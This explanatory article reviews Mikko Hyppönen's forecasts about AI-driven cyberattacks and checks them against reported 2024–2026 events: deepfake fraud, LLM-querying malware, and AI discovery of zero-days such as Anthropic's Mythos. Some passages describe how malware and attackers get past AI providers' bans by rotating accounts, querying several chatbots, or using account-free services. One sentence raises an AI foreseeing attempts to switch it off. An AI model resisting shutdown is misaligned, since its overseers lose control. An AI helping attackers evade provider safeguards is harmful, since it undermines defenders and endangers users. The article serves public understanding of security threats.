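# Mikko Hyppönen's forecast of automated cyberattacks and an AI-versus-AI arms race

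## Who is Mikko Hyppönen, and how did he come to expect AI attacks?

Mikko Hyppönen is a Finnish researcher of malware, which is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer. In talks and interviews since 2023, he has forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will find unknown flaws in software and run whole attack campaigns without people, so fast that only defensive AI could keep up. In 2018, he still did not expect criminals to launch such attacks in the near future.

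Hyppönen was born in 1969 and learned to program on a Commodore 64 home computer. Games loaded too slowly, so he taught himself assembly language, the low-level code closest to what a processor runs, and by 14 he was selling his own programs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Virus hunter*. In 1991 he joined the Finnish company Data Fellows as a database programmer. In late 2023, he said on a Forcepoint podcast, *The Spark of an AI Article in 1983, with Mikko Hypponen*, that his boss gave him his first virus sample on a floppy disk because he could read assembly, and that he printed out the code and worked through it with a pencil for a couple of days. Three years after he joined the company, the trade journal Virus Bulletin published a profile of him and a virus analysis he had written. Martin (2016) retrieved both from the archive for *Throwback Thursday* to mark Hyppönen's 25th anniversary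 at the firm.

Data Fellows became F-Secure in 1999. In 2022 F-Secure split in two, and the business side took the name WithSecure. Hyppönen was chief research officer for most of this period. In June 2025 he left for Sensofusion, a Finnish company that makes anti-drone systems, as SecurityWeek's *Mikko Hypponen Leaves Anti-Malware Industry to Fight Against Drones* reported. He is chief research officer and a part-owner there.

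Until mid-2025, he made his forecasts while working for companies that sold automated defences, and his view that only automated defences will work was good for their sales. heise online's *These are the acute dangers of open source AI systems* discloses that WithSecure, his employer at the time, paid for the reporter's stay in Finland when he gave a 2024 interview at the company's conference. These ties don't make him wrong, and he did not always sound the alarm. In 2018, in Computer Weekly's *Offensive AI unlikely in the near future, says Mikko Hypponen*, he dismissed as "marketing hype" the claim that criminals were already using AI. IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* noted that he had already changed industries when he told the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 that defenders were ahead in AI.

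### The life of a flaw

Suppose a firm sells a booking program to ten thousand clinics, and a flaw in the code lets an outsider read patients' files. In January, an attacker finds the flaw. It is a zero-day because the firm doesn't know about it and no fix exists. The attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants, and starts copying files in February. In March, a security company notices the strange traffic and warns the firm. In April, the firm publishes a patch, an update that fixes the flaw.

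From that day the flaw is an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known and a fix is available, but clinics that have not installed the update are still vulnerable. A clinic that installs the update in July has been exposed for three months to a flaw anybody could read about.

Suppose that the attacker also runs a malware campaign, an organised effort to plant malware on the clinics' computers that includes everything from choosing the targets to reacting when defenders block the attack. The reaction matters most for Hyppönen's forecast, because people still did it by hand when he described it on the Forcepoint podcast. For example, a security company's systems spot and block a malicious web address while the attackers are asleep. The attackers find out the next morning, register a new address and change their settings. By then, hours or days have passed. In a fully automated attack, no person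 would direct this or any other step after the launch.

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text and code, and it can write both. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Defensive AI is AI used to find and fix flaws, or to detect and stop attacks. "Deep scam" is Hyppönen's term for a fraud that automation extends from a few victims to thousands. It need not involve faked video or voice, despite the resemblance to "deepfake".

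### Why defenders automated first

Antivirus companies received more suspicious files, called samples, than their staff could check for harm. Before F-Secure used machine learning (software that learns to sort cases from examples), it analysed 10,000 to 15,000 samples a day, Hyppönen told Computer Weekly in 2018. With machine learning it analysed up to 650,000. He called this a fifty-fold gain, though his figures give a range of about 43 to 65 times, and they measure the number of samples analysed, not the accuracy of the results. F-Secure needed to automate this volume of work because, he said, there were not enough skilled people in the world to do it by hand. In a March 2023 interview with the investment firm Baillie Gifford, published as *Mikko Hyppönen*, he estimated that it would take 100,000 researchers.

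In the early system, algorithms sorted harmful programs from harmless ones and had to flag any they could not classify. A human analyst settled those cases, then improved the algorithm so that it could handle similar ones. People remained part of this process for a long time. In *What's The Deal With Machine Learning?*, F-Secure's Andrew Patel (2016) put the number of new samples at 500,000 a day. According to Patel, software grouped the samples into clusters, but staff still identified and labelled any new kind of cluster and wrote the rules for blocking exploits by hand.

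By late 2023 Hyppönen was describing a defensive process that involved hardly any people. Security companies run decoy machines that attract attacks. Their software collects the samples, analyses them, classifies them as harmful or harmless, builds a way to detect the harmful ones, tests it and sends it to customers.

In his own words, Hyppönen consistently dates the start of this work to 2005. *Malware and machine learning*, his Help Net Security article of 3 April 2023, gives 2005 as the year when the labs began to automate analysis, and on the podcast later that year he spoke of 18 years of automated detection, which also points to 2005. Reporters' paraphrases of his interviews give different dates. The 2018 article says he had been involved in machine-learning security for eight years, which points to 2010, while Baillie Gifford dates F-Secure's AI software to "two decades ago", or about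 2003.

Colleagues at F-Secure support his account. According to Patel, the company built an engine in late 2005 that rated how suspicious a file was, at first only to reduce false alarms from another product feature, and added it to its products in 2006. Aksela (2019), in *Project Blackfin has launched*, also says machine learning was in production from 2006. So 2005 seems a safe date for the laboratory work and 2006 for the release to customers. The 2010 date may refer only to Hyppönen's own part in the work. Some of the confusion probably arose because, as he admitted in 2018, the team did not realise at the time that it was building machine learning.

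Attackers felt no such pressure, because a criminal needs only enough victims to make a living, while a defender has to judge every incoming file. Hyppönen made much the same point in August 2022 in SC Media's *Mikko Hyppönen*, saying that the gangs had not taken up AI because they were "doing fine" without it.

### The skills argument

In an interview that Computer Weekly published shortly before his keynote at Infosecurity Europe in London on 6 June 2018, Hyppönen said he had not seen a single criminal gang use AI in any of the malware campaigns F-Secure had analysed. He added, "I don't think we will any time soon." That year he also told Vatu, in *F-Secure's Mikko Hyppönen on IoT, AI in Cybersec and Privacy*, that attackers were "not yet" using machine learning.

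Hyppönen concluded that criminal machine learning was "way in the future" because anyone with the skills to build an AI attack could find a better job legally. Machine learning experts were so scarce that a company like F-Secure would bring them in from anywhere and pay them well. By contrast, most of the criminals he had met through his work with the police said they had technical skills but could not earn a legal living from them, and would have much preferred a job that did not leave them worrying about being caught.

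The argument is reasonable for the average specialist, but it holds only if nearly all specialists stay honest, since one who does not can build a tool and sell it to hundreds of people who could never have built it themselves. It also assumes that crime pays worse than legal work. By late 2023 Hyppönen was describing ransomware gangs (ransomware is malware that locks up a victim's data for money) that paid salaries, ran recruitment departments and held fortunes in Bitcoin. A gang like that could presumably afford a machine-learning engineer. The argument also covers only people who turn to crime for money. A government can offer an expert a legal salary to carry out attacks, and the first LLM-driven virus Hyppönen saw came from a hobbyist who, by his account in Help Net Security, had no apparent interest in stealing anything.

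Hyppönen said in the same 2018 interview that criminals would probably start using AI platforms if they became widely available and easy to use, perhaps to generate phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). He thought even this would take "some specialised skills".

A year later, Hyppönen thought AI attacks could come soon, as Computer Weekly reported on 13 June 2019 in *AI-enabled cyber attacks a reality soon, warns Mikko Hypponen* (2019). He still believed that AI experts had no need to turn to crime, and he still had not seen an AI attack in the real world. The closest he had seen was criminals feeding junk data to defenders' machine learning systems to corrupt them, which he distinguished from attacks that themselves use machine learning. But the tools had changed, and he told Computer Weekly that criminals would no longer have to find someone with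 a computer science degree because "the barrier to entry is coming down". He said the first AI attacks "could be within the next year". He expected them to be crude at first, but soon good enough for malware to rewrite itself to get around any obstacle it met.

So he kept the claim about experts' motives but dropped the claim that an attacker needs an expert. His forecast had the right direction but came too early. In October 2019 he told Computer Weekly, for its article *AI may open dangerous new frontiers in geopolitics*, "We haven't seen a single example." In August 2022, more than three years after the forecast, he said that criminal gangs still had not started, and predicted that they would "in a year or two".

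In the 2022 interview, Hyppönen repeated his argument that a shortage of machine-learning experts was holding the gangs back, but he also remarked that a simple script in Python, a common programming language, could automate the upkeep of a typical malware campaign. If that is so, the shortage cannot be what kept gangs from at least that kind of automation. Lack of need explains it better. This matters for his later forecasts because easier tools can fix a shortage of skill, but a gang that earns plenty with manual methods still has no reason to change them until defenders make those methods fail.

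ChatGPT came out three months later, in November 2022. LLMs removed the argument's main premise more thoroughly than the easier tools of 2019 had, because users did not have to build or train anything. They could describe a program in plain English and get code back. Hyppönen wrote in April 2023 that these models produce content in all programming languages as well as human ones. Even novices could now develop malicious software, though cruder than what human experts write, according to BenefitsPRO's *Cyberattacks are accelerating with AI's help* (2023). Writing a phishing email, which had required specialised skills in 2018, now took a sentence or two of instructions.

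Hyppönen told Baillie Gifford he had not expected ChatGPT to be so good at understanding programs and finding security flaws in them. "All that happened much faster than I thought," he said. In the April article he said that after 18 years "the wait is over" and malware with AI had arrived. By late 2023 he was saying that the barriers "have completely come down". On both occasions he said that fully automated malware campaigns were possible with existing technology but that nobody had yet seen one.

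### His wider view of AI

"The AI revolution is going to be bigger than the internet revolution," Hyppönen said in TNW's *Cybersecurity guru Mikko Hyppönen's 5 most fearsome AI threats for 2024* (2024), and he expects humans to become the second most intelligent beings on the planet within his lifetime. His timing has varied here too. In October 2019 he thought that superhuman intelligence would take 20 to 30 years and would probably come from simulating a human brain. Baillie Gifford reports that he placed the threat to humanity's existence decades or even centuries away. In his book *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable*, which Tredger (2023) quotes at length in *AI to render humans 'second most intelligent creations'*, he argues that an AI that can program could write a better version of itself, which could write a better one again, and that a system that intelligent might foresee any attempt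 to switch it off. His remedy, he told TNW, is to build AI that understands humanity and shares its long-term interests. In mid-2024 he told heise online that keeping AI contained and pointed at the right goals was important but not a short-term issue, and that he was much more worried about what criminals would do with existing models.

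## Which five AI threats did he name for 2024, and what became of the first three?

On 1 January 2024, TNW published Hyppönen's five biggest worries about AI for the year ahead. They were deepfakes (faked images, video or voices), deep scams, malware that uses an LLM, the discovery of zero-days, and automated malware. TNW listed them "in no particular order", but he ranked fully automated malware first.

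| Threat | What he told TNW | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | He had seen three convincing financial scams and expected many more | "in a very short time" |
| Deep scams | One fraudster could deceive 10,000 people at once | None |
| LLM-enabled malware | Three self-rewriting worms worked, but none had turned up in a real network | None |
| Zero-days | Attackers would find them with AI | "probably a reality in the shorter term" |
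| Automated malware | Campaigns without people would set good AI against bad AI | Soon, in TNW's paraphrase |

The five threats are worries more than predictions. TNW's headline ties them all to 2024, but Hyppönen mentions the year only twice in the quotations, once to recommend a precaution against deepfakes and once to say he did not expect superhuman AI in 2024. A WithSecure session at the V2 Security conference on 1 May 2024 used the headline as its title, and Hyppönen still stood by the list in mid-2024, when he gave heise online the same five worries.

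Deepfakes were the only threat for which he gave both a starting number and a rough deadline. For deep scams, he described what a fraudster could do, which no later event can prove wrong. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a forecast that is easier to check, grading how much AI would help attackers by type of attack and level of skill. It expected novices to get a "significant uplift" in phishing and similar deception, though from a low base, and saw only a "realistic possibility" that AI would help the most skilled attackers make better malware.

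### Deepfakes

In April 2023 Hyppönen wrote in Help Net Security that fraudsters often used realistic pictures of invented people, but that the abuse of deepfakes depicting real people was still "relatively small in scale". Nine months later he had seen only three financial scams with convincing deepfakes. He expected the number to grow quickly, which TNW attributed to the tools becoming better, cheaper and easier to get. TNW also cited a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud attempts during 2023, reported by Onfido, which sells identity checks. The figure counts attempts, not losses, and a rise that large can start from very few cases.

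His precaution was a safe word that colleagues or relatives agree on in advance. Anyone who gets a request for money on a call asks for the word before paying. He admitted that it sounded "a little bit ridiculous" but called it cheap insurance. On the Forcepoint podcast in late 2023, he had said that there was no technical solution to calls that fake a boss's voice, but that only a handful of employees in any company can move its money, so those are the people to train.

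The best-known case came within weeks of the list. An employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after joining a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues.

Even so, Hyppönen told WithSecure's Sphere conference that he doubted claims about how dangerous deepfakes had been so far. He said people still ran most scams, usually against consumers. SC Media UK's *Mikko*, which reported the talk, is undated, but the talk was probably in 2024. He closed by saying that nobody can choose only the benefits of a technology, which matches heise online's account of the 2024 keynote. But Computable reported that at the 2023 conference he spoke of "Artificial Evil" and called for AI regulation. If the talk was in 2024, he was still sceptical a few months after the Arup fraud.

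There is now more reason to worry. Markovic (2026) reported in *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* that US prosecutors allege a group took more than $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. A caller would use AI to imitate the chief executive's voice or face, then send an employee to supposed lawyers, who gave payment instructions. A British financial technology company lost $11.6 million, two American hospital systems together lost nearly $7.8 million, and a pet food company lost $5.2 million.

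One of the three defendants, who mostly played the lawyers, kept a handwritten script with lines to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues. Hyppönen had described the same trick on the podcast in 2023, in a case with no mention of a deepfake. A caller posing as the chairman told a clerk that he was putting the clerk on an "insider list" and that the conversation must stay secret. The later group used AI to impersonate the chief executive more convincingly, but the rest of its method was old. A safe word could have stopped the first call but not the calls from the fake lawyers, because an employee has no agreed word with strangers.

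In the newest official loss figures, which cover 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints "referencing AI", as PPC Land puts it, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all internet crime complaints it received that year and 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses. The average loss was just under $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Besides deepfakes, the category includes uses such as fake social media profiles and identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

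SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right, because many victims never learn that AI was involved, though a few may wrongly suspect it was. The FBI had not reported these losses separately before, so its figures can't show how fast the losses grew after Hyppönen's forecast.

The Consumer Federation of America estimates AI fraud losses at $6.3 billion, in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The federation probably scaled up the FBI's number to allow for unreported crime, so its estimate adds little independent evidence about AI.

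Attempted deepfake attacks are common. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 41% of corporate security chiefs reported deepfake voice attacks in the previous year, according to Kobie (2026), in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls*. The share for video calls was 36%, according to Markovic. These figures include attacks that failed. Still, Hyppönen knew of only a handful of convincing cases at the start of 2024, and his forecast of rapid growth looks correct.

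### Deep scams

TNW's example of a fraud that could grow into a deep scam was the "Tinder Swindler", a conman who took an estimated $10 million from women he met online. Hyppönen said such a fraudster could use LLMs to write and translate messages, and so work on 10,000 victims at once instead of three or four.

Suppose a romance fraudster works eight hours a day, writing to four victims for two hours each, and eventually takes $20,000 from each, or $80,000 in total. Writing to 10,000 victims by hand at the same rate would take 2,500 fraudsters. If an LLM does the writing, one fraudster can make the same $80,000 by taking an average of $8 from each of the 10,000. The LLM can therefore be far less persuasive than a person and the scam will still be profitable, as long as the model is cheap to run.

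Language is another limit that LLMs remove. On the podcast, Hyppönen said that romance scammers could only deceive people whose language they spoke. Finnish has about five million speakers, and he thought LLMs were probably already better at it than he was. Fraudsters who advertise holiday homes that don't exist usually steal photographs from real listings, and a suspicious customer can find the originals with an image search. Image generators let these fraudsters use photographs that have no originals to find.

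But scammers also have to launder the money, and an LLM that can chat with 10,000 people does not do that for them. In the $129 million case, prosecutors say two of the three defendants handled the laundering, and the money went to accounts in nine countries. The case was also nearly the opposite of a deep scam, with a few large victims and a man reading from a script.

There is some evidence that attackers now automate conversations. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described phishing in which a model keeps up a believable exchange over many messages before the attacker sends anything malicious. An Iranian government-backed group gave Google's Gemini model a target's biography and asked it for a persona the target would respond to. This is espionage against chosen people, though, not mass fraud. Google said it had no evidence yet of criminals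 using autonomous AI agents in real attacks.

Sellers in the criminal market also cater to fraud. Almost every notable AI tool on sale in underground forums in 2025 offered help with phishing, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). The advertisements show what sellers think criminals want, but they don't measure how much victims have lost.

The clearest increase in scale is in advertising fraud. In *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026), Lindsay Kaye of the security company HUMAN Security says that campaigns that used to involve tens of fake apps now involve hundreds, because AI makes the apps' content so easy to produce. This is closer to Hyppönen's point about generated holiday homes than to his example of 10,000 simultaneous victims.

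Overall fraud figures show no jump of the size he described. Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% in 2025, to just over a million, and losses from online fraud rose from $16 billion to $17.7 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. If many fraudsters had gone from four victims to 10,000, the rise would probably have been steeper. But people who lose $8 rarely report it to the FBI, so these figures would miss the smallest deep scams. LLMs have clearly made fraudsters more productive, but there is no good evidence yet of one person running thousands of scam conversations at once.

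### Malware that rewrites itself

Antivirus programs traditionally recognise malware by its signature, a stretch of code that analysts have seen before. A worm, malware that copies itself between computers, can evade these programs if its code changes with every copy. Hyppönen told TNW that his team had found three worms that used an LLM to change their code this way. All three worked and were on the code-sharing site GitHub, but nobody had found one in a real network. He had been less careful on the podcast a few months earlier, when he counted malware of this kind among "real attacks done by our enemies".

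The first example he saw was the hobbyist's virus LLMorpher. Its author described what the program does in English and used OpenAI's GPT to turn the description into new code for each infected file. The weakness of the idea is that every copy still does the same thing despite its new code, so Hyppönen recommended in April 2023 that security software look for malicious behaviour.

In mid-2024, CETaS (2024), a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found no noticeable rise in detections of new malware since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023.

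Google first saw malware query an LLM in a live operation in June 2025, when APT28, a Russian government-backed group, was using a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. The program used an LLM to generate commands for collecting documents and system information, but it did not rewrite itself. Another program Google found that month, PROMPTFLUX, had a function for rewriting itself, in one version every hour, but it was unfinished and could not break into a device. When Google Threat Intelligence Group published these findings, nearly two years after the list, attackers were using LLMs inside malware, but self-rewriting malware was still experimental.

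In February 2026, Google saw no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from AI-enabled malware. The same month, Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) described the malware's practical impact as limited and "largely experimental", and noted that ordinary programmed rules could often do the same job.

By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had described PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends an LLM a description of the phone's screen and taps where the LLM's reply specifies. Suspected Russian attackers had also used LLMs to disguise malware by padding it with harmless code, such as the 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight-saving status in one program.

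Ordinary criminals' AI-written code can be clumsy. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reported that in June 2026 an intruder used stolen passwords to enter a company's network, then ran an AI-written script to map its users and computers. The script's title included "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", and it still had a placeholder where a server's name should have been. But the script worked, and signatures were useless against it because nobody had seen that exact code before.

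McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, found that existing behavioural detection stops AI-written code before it runs. McBroom works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells such detection, but the finding is consistent with Hyppönen's advice from 2023.

It is hard to know how much AI-written malware analysts miss. In November 2026 Kaye told Zorz that in her current job she had not, to her knowledge, taken apart any malware written entirely by AI. Compiling code into a form that a computer can run directly removes the neat comments that often show an AI wrote it. The known samples may therefore be worse than the average AI-written malware, because clumsy code is the easiest to recognise as an LLM's work.

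### Are closed models safer?

The three worms depended on OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could block them. If attackers download a model and run it on their own server, nobody can cut them off. Hyppönen told TNW that the ability to cut off attackers was an advantage of closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, over open models, which anyone can download. In mid-2024 he told heise online that he loved open source but saw no way to stop people from removing an open model's safety restrictions. He said that many of the models criminals used came from Llama, Meta's open model, and that criminals didn't care about the licence.

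WormGPT, an early criminal chatbot that appeared in July 2023, is evidence for his view. It was reportedly a modified version of the open model GPT-J, according to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks. Providers of closed models also cut abusers off. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY. Anthropic banned 832 accounts, about two-thirds of which had used its AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Providers can also learn from abusers. Iranian hackers who wanted help with a script gave Gemini the address of their control server and the encryption key, which helped Google disrupt their operations.

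But a ban comes after the abuse, and the attacker can return. In May 2026 Google described attackers using automated tools to open new accounts and pool them, so losing one account has little effect. PROMPTSPY's operators could replace its access keys remotely. In September, TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reported on CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries four AI services before it acts and can continue if it loses one. In a test, Check Point also showed that malware could exchange messages with its operator through two chatbots that required no account, so there was no account to block.

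Many criminals seem content to use closed models anyway. The sellers of a criminal AI service called Xanthorox advertised it as an independent model, but Google found that it ran on commercial ones. In IT Pro's *AI is now a ‘standard part of the attacker toolkit’*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout said that criminals increasingly use commercial models. In 2023 Hyppönen expected that malware would eventually carry its own downloaded model, but Check Point Research thinks most attackers will prefer malware that contacts a model hosted elsewhere, because a built-in one makes the malware much bigger.

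The ability to cut someone off depends on who runs the model. PROMPTSTEAL used an open model, Alibaba's Qwen, but reached it through the hosting company Hugging Face, which could have blocked it. APT28 could then have moved Qwen to its own server, which it could not do with Gemini. Hyppönen is right about that advantage of closed models, but it is smaller than he suggested because attackers can switch accounts when they are blocked.

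Supporters of open models usually reply that these models should be compared with what criminals can already do using closed ones, and the evidence from 2026 helps their case. They also argue that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run privately. Hyppönen, for example, told heise online that WithSecure's rules did not allow him to share internal documents or its closed source code with AI systems. A model on the company's own server could at least avoid the risk of sending such material to an outside provider.

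He suggested a compromise in which users could change most of a model but not its safety checks, which would run online. He was not sure it would work. Users who have the whole model can skip the online checks, and if the provider withholds a part the model needs, the model is no longer fully open.

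## Can AI now find zero-days, and are defenders still ahead?

AI can now find zero-days, and in 2026 defenders used it to find thousands of serious flaws. As far as anyone can tell, defenders are still ahead of attackers at finding flaws. But they fix them much more slowly than they find them, and attackers often strike before a fix reaches the people who need it.

When Hyppönen put the discovery of zero-days on his list for 2024, he told TNW, "We're not exactly there yet." As evidence that it would come soon, he cited a thesis by a student working at WithSecure. The student started with an ordinary user's access to a Windows 11 computer and fully automated the search for flaws that would give that user administrator rights. Hyppönen said the thesis was "too good," and WithSecure decided to keep it secret.

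The secrecy makes it hard to judge how much the thesis proved. His public description doesn't make clear whether the student used an LLM, or whether the flaws were zero-days or known mistakes in how people set up Windows, which an ordinary script can look for. The student also started with an account on the computer, while an attacker usually has to get in first.

At WithSecure's Sphere conference, probably later in 2024, Hyppönen said that finding zero-days with AI was "close to being able to be done today", according to SC Media UK. LLMs had already been trained on the public code on GitHub. The next step would be to give one a program in binary form, the form a computer runs, and have it find the bugs and write exploits for them. "Then you have unlimited zero days," he said. Companies often sell software only in binary form, which even experts read slowly. He thought this use of AI would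 be good for companies that searched their own programs, but "awful if others do". A software maker that finds a flaw first can fix it before attackers have a working zero-day.

### The Black Hat claim

In his opening talk at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 6 August 2025, Hyppönen called AI "one of the few fields where defenders are ahead of the attackers" and said he was "already losing count" of the zero-days that LLMs had found (IT Brew). Gonzales (2025), in *Black Hat 2025*, paraphrased him more cautiously, as believing that defenders "may currently hold the advantage". Hyppönen also told the audience that security was better than ever, and Grunwald, in *Black Hat*, reported his view that software was becoming more secure.

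Some evidence had been published by then. In November 2024, Google's Project Zero team described how an AI agent had found a previously unknown flaw. According to Google Cloud, Project Zero and Google DeepMind had built an agent called Big Sleep to find such flaws. In June 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a study called CyberGym, in which AI models searched 188 large open-source code bases and found 15 zero-days.

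*AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, describes two contests that gave a better idea of speed and cost. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code in four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The contest also led to the disclosure of 18 real flaws. Earlier that year, an automated tool called XBOW reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a "bug bounty" platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. It submitted nearly 1,060 reports, of which the companies had confirmed and fixed 130, or about 12%. The other reports weren't necessarily wrong, but people still had to read them.

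Researchers and security companies did nearly all of this work, which fits what Hyppönen said. But it is weak evidence about who was ahead, because researchers publish the flaws they find and attackers keep theirs secret.

Ian Paterson, who runs the security company Plurilock, told IT Brew at the conference that attackers "definitely have an edge" because they have no compliance department to slow them down. He and Hyppönen could both have been right, because Hyppönen was talking about what AI tools had found and Paterson about how quickly each side can put a new tool to use. Paterson's point mattered a great deal in 2026, when the delays came after vulnerabilities had been discovered.

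Hyppönen has returned to the subject at least twice since. In March 2026 he spoke to Willems in *From Viruses to Cyberwar*, a podcast from the CyberNova conference in Antwerp, which was held on 24 March according to SuperNova, one of the organisers. He said that generative AI can read years of a company's logs, learn what is normal and flag anything odd, and that attackers find it "very hard" to avoid doing anything unusual. He called himself an optimist, but his argument was about detecting attacks, and he did not say whether attackers or defenders were better at finding flaws.

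He came closer to that question in an undated ICTbusiness interview, *In the Age of AI, Drones and Ubiquitous Software*, which was online by late April 2026. According to the reporter's paraphrase, he thought attackers still seemed "slightly behind" in generative AI. He also said new models were already quicker than people at finding unknown flaws, and called them "great and awful at the same time". So he probably still held the Black Hat view in early 2026, though perhaps less strongly. The interview came before the summer's rise in zero-day attacks, but it is unclear whether he gave it before or after the biggest news of that spring.

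### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Hyppönen was losing count of zero-days in 2025, and far more followed. On 27 January 2026, the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced twelve zero-days, all found by an AI system built by the company AISLE. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the company's statement that it also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws catalogued under 2025 numbers. Experts have checked OpenSSL's code more thoroughly than almost any other, so many skilled people had missed these flaws.

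In April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws and write exploits for them without expert guidance. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on part of the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two. For an attacker, this ninety-fold jump matters more than the number of flaws found, because using a flaw requires a working exploit.

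Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly. Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* describes how the company instead gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. They could use it only for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was for defenders to use AI to find vulnerabilities before attackers did, as Hyppönen had hoped at Sphere.

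The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen questioned that explanation and wondered whether Anthropic lacked the computing power for a general release, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*. Other critics argued that all defenders should have the model, not just a chosen few. Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, called Mythos "a real but incremental step", but added that models from five years earlier could not have found these flaws.

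By May, Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to *Shaking Pandora's Box* (2026), a Louisiana State University interview with two of its cybersecurity researchers. Cloudflare, which protects more than 24 million websites, found 2,000 flaws in a month, while its bug bounty had reportedly led to 359 fixes since 2014. The comparison is slightly unfair because one figure counts flaws found and the other counts flaws fixed, but the difference is very large.

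Also in May, Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had used AI to find a new flaw, write a working exploit and prepare a large-scale attack. LSU calls this the first confirmed case of AI "autonomously" generating a zero-day exploit. That may be too strong, because in Expert Insights' *AI Has Changed The Speed And Scale Of Cyberattacks*, Stuart McKenzie of Mandiant, Google's incident response company, describes what seems to be the same case as attackers collaborating to find the flaw with AI. That flaw was in a content-sharing platform, and Google helped the maker patch it.

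### Did AI cause the rise in zero-day attacks?

Attackers were exploiting many more zero-days by the summer of 2026. Google counted 22 in August, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). At August's rate, attackers would exploit 264 zero-days in a year, compared with about 96 in 2025.

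Chance alone probably can't explain this. If exploited zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would come about once every 440 months. But they aren't independent, because one group may use several flaws in a single campaign, which can raise a month's total considerably. Google may also have singled out August because its total was unusually high.

Even if the rise is real, AI may not be the cause. Google counts only the attacks that somebody notices, so better detection also raises the figure. Defenders were adding AI to their detection systems during the same period. Governments at war may also want more zero-days for spying and sabotage. To link the rise to AI, analysts would have to find out how attackers discovered each flaw, which they rarely can.

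Even so, AI probably contributed. The timing fits, the case from May shows that attackers can use AI this way, and Microsoft has seen some Chinese state hackers use AI tools to search for flaws. Nobody can tell from the monthly counts how much it contributed.

### Finding flaws

Hyppönen's claim that defenders are ahead is strongest when it comes to finding zero-days. Defenders found more than 10,000 serious flaws through Glasswing alone, while the first confirmed case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit dates only from May 2026. Attackers keep some of their discoveries secret, but they would have to be hiding a great many to close that gap. Software makers also have the source code of their own programs, whereas attackers often have only the binary.

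Defenders may not keep their lead. On 27 August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other signatories published an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). Some of the signatories sell AI models, security products or both, so they benefit from a sense of urgency. But CERT-EU, a public body, had reached much the same conclusion, noting that freely downloadable models were catching up with the best closed ones.

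Before the Mythos announcement, CERT-EU staff had also built a system of AI agents to find software flaws, using publicly available models. Each agent looked for a different type of flaw and shared what it learned with the others. The system consistently found real, exploitable flaws in software of the quality that organisations use. CERT-EU warned that any well-resourced attacker could build something similar.

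A case from October shows how short a head start can be. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could use the flaws to take over the computer behind a website, so the discoverers planned to release the fix before announcing them. Dan Lorenc, who had been warned that something was coming in PHP, wrote that his team independently found the same problem that night. He then released fixed versions early, and the flaws became public more than six hours ahead of schedule. An attacker who heard the same warning could have started the same search.

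### Fixing flaws

Finding a flaw first helps defenders only if they also fix it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The maker's AI finds 80 of them, and an attacker's AI, searching independently, finds ten. If the maker fixes all 80, about two of the attacker's ten flaws will still work. If the maker has time to fix only eight, about nine will.

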